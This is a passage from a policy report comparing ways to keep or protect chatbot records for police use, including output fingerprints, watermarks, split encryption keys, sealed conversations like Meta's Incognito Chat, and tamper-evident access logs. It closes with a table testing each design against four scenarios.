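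This method fails if the offender has the whole text reworded. Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, tested what a provider could still find. They stored 3,000 answers from each of three language models, had another model paraphrase them, and searched the store for the closest match to each paraphrase. One search compared words, and the other compared vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They set each search to wrongly match 1% of human-written texts.

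| Method | Unchanged text found | Heavily paraphrased text found |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's word choices (two models) | 100% | 51–56% |
| Search by words | 100% | 96–98% |
| Search by vectors | 100% | 85–88% |

The search remained fairly accurate in larger stores. With 15 million outputs, it found 97.3% of paraphrases of text modelled on old books and 80.4% of those modelled on Wikipedia. It worked best on texts of at least 50 tokens, and at 20 tokens it found fewer than a quarter. Repeated paraphrasing reduces its accuracy more. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of detection methods, cites a result in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut the accuracy of this kind of search by 75%.

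These figures overstate how well fingerprints work, because the best method was the search by words, which needs the readable outputs. The vector search is closer to a true fingerprint, but it found less, and a vector still reveals roughly what a text is about. A 1% error rate is also far too high for naming suspects. If the fraudster had written the email without AI, the search would have a one in a hundred chance of pointing to somebody else's account. A provider could require a much closer match, but it would then miss more paraphrases. The stray line in the Porto email suggests that the fraudster pasted the chatbot's text without reading it closely, and a strict match is enough for such cases.

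Watermarks don't require stored chat records, but they are much less useful to police because they show which company's system wrote a text, not which account it came from. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested three watermarking methods against the standards that US federal courts apply to scientific evidence. Paraphrasing each text once removed every watermark they had detected with two of the methods, and 98.3% with the third. The third method also flagged 5.4% of the paraphrased human-written texts. Even before any text was altered, the detectors missed between 70% and 83% of the watermarked texts. These misses are probably due in large part to the set-up, since the test used small models and only 30 texts per method, and Krishna and colleagues' watermark had been perfect on unaltered text. In both studies, paraphrasing made watermarks much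 harder to detect.

European policy has made watermarks compulsory and fingerprints optional. The EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Since 2 December 2026, this duty has applied to systems that were already on the market. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) explains how to comply. Its first draft called for fingerprinting or logging "where necessary", but the final version makes both optional, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields. A provider that uses either must limit it to outputs, keep the records for a limited time and give users control over what it logs. The code states that none of this creates a general commitment to retain prompts. Police get free and unlimited use of the detection tools. But text of 200 tokens or fewer needs no watermark,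 so the 120-word Porto email would not need one.

Fingerprints make some kinds of mass searching impossible. Nobody can search a store of hashes for everyone who mentioned abortion pills, because the search needs the exact text. But a government that holds an anonymous leaflet has that text and could use it to find which account produced the leaflet, just as the Porto police would with the email. A fingerprint tied to an account is also personal data, so a law that made providers keep everyone's would have to pass the same tests as other general retention in the EU.

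### Splitting the key

Another design stores whole conversations in encrypted form. The provider has to read a prompt to answer it, but it then encrypts the chat with a public key, which can lock files but not unlock them, and erases the readable copy. The private key that unlocks them is split among several bodies.

Suppose the provider, a criminal court, the data protection authority, the ombudsman and a university each hold a share of a decryption key, and any three of them can open a chat together. The police get an order for one account and send it to all five. Each checks the order, and if three approve, they apply their shares to that account's files only. The complete key never exists in one place, so opening one account's files does not open the rest.

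It takes three points to determine a parabola. The formula 7 + 2x + 3x² can hide the secret number 7, which is its value at x = 0. The five shares are its values at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. The first three holders can recover the secret by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7, and any other three can do so with different multipliers. Two holders learn nothing useful, because for every possible secret there is a parabola that passes through it and their two points. Real systems use the same method with enormous numbers.

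*A Secure and Privacy-Friendly Logging Scheme* (2024), a proposal for company logs, argues against trusting one keyholder because attackers would concentrate on that person, who could also take a bribe, give in to threats or lose the key. If each of the five holders has a 5% chance of being compromised by an attacker over ten years, and these risks are independent, the chance that at least three are compromised is about 0.1%.

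Splitting access to records among several holders protects people less if one government can order enough of them to cooperate. *Secret Sharing With Trusted Third Parties Using Piggy Bank Protocol* (2016) would split access to a locked phone among the police, the judiciary and the manufacturer, with any two able to open it. The police and the judiciary could therefore open it without the manufacturer, so the scheme protects people only where judges are independent. Putting some of the shares abroad would make it harder for one state to compel enough holders, but it would also bring back the need for foreign approval, which governments complain about.

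China has built a similar division of records for AI agents. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system, due to launch in the third quarter of 2026, that ties each registered agent to a verified person or company. The websites an agent visits learn neither its owner's identity nor which pseudonym belongs to it. The Ministry of Public Security holds the identities and the State Information Center holds the links between agents and pseudonyms, so naming an agent's owner requires records from both.

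Investigators could use an identity system like this to solve a case such as Porto without any stored conversation, if registrars required the agent's identifier before selling a web address. It would not prove guilt, since an offender could register an agent in somebody else's name. Some of the paper's authors work for bodies that run the system, but they concede that the two agencies are separated only institutionally, so a state able to compel both can identify anyone. They argue that doing so would at least leave a trail in two places.

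Many security experts oppose any access of this kind. EFF and more than 80 other organisations, companies and experts wrote to the European Commission that no technical method can give police lawful access to end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, while keeping them secure. They were objecting to its planned encryption roadmap, which the Commission says is meant to identify ways for police to read encrypted data. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) argues that a method of access built for good purposes could also be used to track and target users on a large scale and in ways that are hard to detect.

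Whether a split key would make chatbot records safer depends on what it replaces. Companies can't read end-to-end encrypted messages today, so giving anyone a key makes those messages less safe. Most chatbot providers can already read everything they store, so a split key for saved chats would remove that access. A law that kept deleted chats locked for a year would be safer than one that kept them readable, but more dangerous than erasing them after 30 days. In every case, users would have to trust that the provider had erased the readable copy.

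The design alone also doesn't help the Porto police find the account, because nobody can search locked chats for the text of an email. Fingerprints would have to identify the account first, and the keyholders could then open the one relevant conversation.

### Conversations the provider cannot read

Instead of locking the chat after answering, a provider can make sure that it never sees it. On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode for its AI assistant in WhatsApp and in its own app. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, describe how it works:

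1. The user's phone asks Meta's server to prove which program it is running. If this differs from the version that Meta has published, the phone sends nothing.
2. The phone encrypts the message and sends it through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay knows who is writing but cannot read the message. Meta receives the message without learning who sent it.
3. A sealed area of the server's chips decrypts the message, and the model answers it there. Meta's own administrators cannot look inside.
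4. The sealed area encrypts the answer, sends it back and erases everything.

Since Meta keeps no readable chats from this mode, police with a warrant, divorce lawyers and burglars could not get any from the company. Meta would also struggle to obey a secret order to start recording, because phones would not connect to a changed program unless the company published the new version. The drawback for users is that the assistant remembers nothing from one session to the next.

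This protection depends on hardware and on honest partners. The security company Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system, eight of them serious, including a way for the software that manages the server to read the protected memory. Meta fixed the serious ones before launch. A second firm, NCC Group, reviewed an earlier feature built on the same system and warned that users' anonymity depends on Meta not colluding with the relay. Researchers have also broken the protections of this kind of chip in the laboratory. Companies can also withdraw protections. Days before announcing Incognito Chat, Meta ended the optional end-to-end encryption of Instagram messages, saying that few people used it.

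The seal also limits how the company can respond to misuse. The model can still refuse a request, and classifiers inside the sealed area can block a harmful answer or temporarily lock out someone who keeps trying. But Meta never learns that this happened, and no employee can review the conversation or call the police unless the user reports it. If Darren Zhou had used a sealed chatbot, OpenAI could not have reported him to the FBI. Sealing also hides the attacks that Anthropic detects by comparing many requests, because the sealed area keeps no record of past requests.

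Companies have their own reason to like a system in which they cannot read chats. The lawsuits against chatbot makers, including those over Tumbler Ridge, depend largely on what the company knew, and a company that monitors its users more carefully creates more evidence against itself. A company without access to chats can say it knew nothing, although Christakis and Swire expect plaintiffs to argue that it should have known and to examine how it designed its classifiers.

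Police will probably object, as they have to encrypted messaging. Christakis and Swire reply that investigators have many other sources, such as location records, device data and cloud backups. That is true of a fraud like the one in Porto, which leaves traces with other companies, but less true when the only warning of a crime is what somebody typed to a chatbot.

A sealed system could still provide some warning by reporting the type of problem without the text, as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is designed to do for business customers, or by saving flagged conversations under a split key. Either approach would bring back the problem of wrong flags and the question of who decides what the classifier looks for.

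### Recording who looks

The last group of designs leaves the stored records unchanged and logs who opens them. An insider with enough access can edit an ordinary log. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. *VAMS* (2018) proposes such a log for requests to see confidential data. Officials sign their requests, several servers hold the log, and both auditors and the people whose data was requested can check it. Spreading the log over several servers makes it possible to detect whether somebody is showing auditors one version and users another, and it preserves the evidence if an agency closes.

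A log shows only the access that somebody records. *Transparent decryption* prevents unrecorded access by splitting the decryption key into shares and tying their use to the log. In *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023), the keyholders are programs that use their shares only if the request already appears in the public log. Anyone who finds an unexplained entry, or who cannot access the log, should assume that somebody has read their data. Researchers have proposed using transparent decryption for search warrants.

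Publishing a request for chat records at once would warn the suspect. The police could instead publish a hash of the request on the first day and the request itself when the investigation ends, so anyone could then check that nobody had changed or backdated it. Notice to users can also wait, but a gag order without a deadline can prevent it permanently.

Outsiders could use the published counts that EFF asks for, with bulk orders listed separately, to see whether access is growing. For reverse searches, a useful report would also include the number of accounts returned and the number of those that police investigated. With sealed chats, referrals would fall simply because the company saw less.

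Logs and counts work only if someone reads them and a court, a regulator or a newspaper can act on what they show. *SoK* (2023), a review of such systems, treats outside bodies that can contest decisions and hold operators to account as an essential part of the design.

### Four tests

The table compares the designs in four situations. In the first, police learn of a crime 200 days after it happened, and the offender has deleted the chat. In the second, they learn of it quickly, but a treaty request takes ten months. In the third, a thief copies everything the provider stores. In the fourth, an agency wants a list of everyone who wrote about some subject. The rows for fingerprints and split keys assume that the provider keeps those records for a year.

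| Design | Late discovery | Foreign request | Breach | Mass searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing instead of storing | Fails, as the chat has gone | Works if police know the account and can renew the freeze | Adds almost nothing to steal | Adds nothing to search |
| Longer storage for flagged chats | Works only if the classifier flagged the chat | Works for flagged chats | Exposes fewer chats, but very sensitive ones | Possible within the flagged chats |
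| Metadata without content | Works only if police know the account | Often avoids the treaty, since US companies may give metadata to foreign police | Exposes who used the service and when | Impossible by subject |
| Output fingerprints | Finds the account, but not the prompts | Could avoid the treaty if the company agrees to name the account | Reveals little if the thief lacks the secret key | Impossible by subject, possible for a known text |
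| Split keys | Works if police know the account | Keeps the chat through the delay, but adds the keyholders' approval | Gives the thief unreadable files, unless three keyholders fail | Impossible unless three keyholders agree to open everything |
| Sealed conversations | Fails, as no record exists | Fails, as no record exists | Nothing to steal | Nothing to search |
| Access logs, notice and counts | No effect | No effect | No protection | Does not prevent it, but can expose it |
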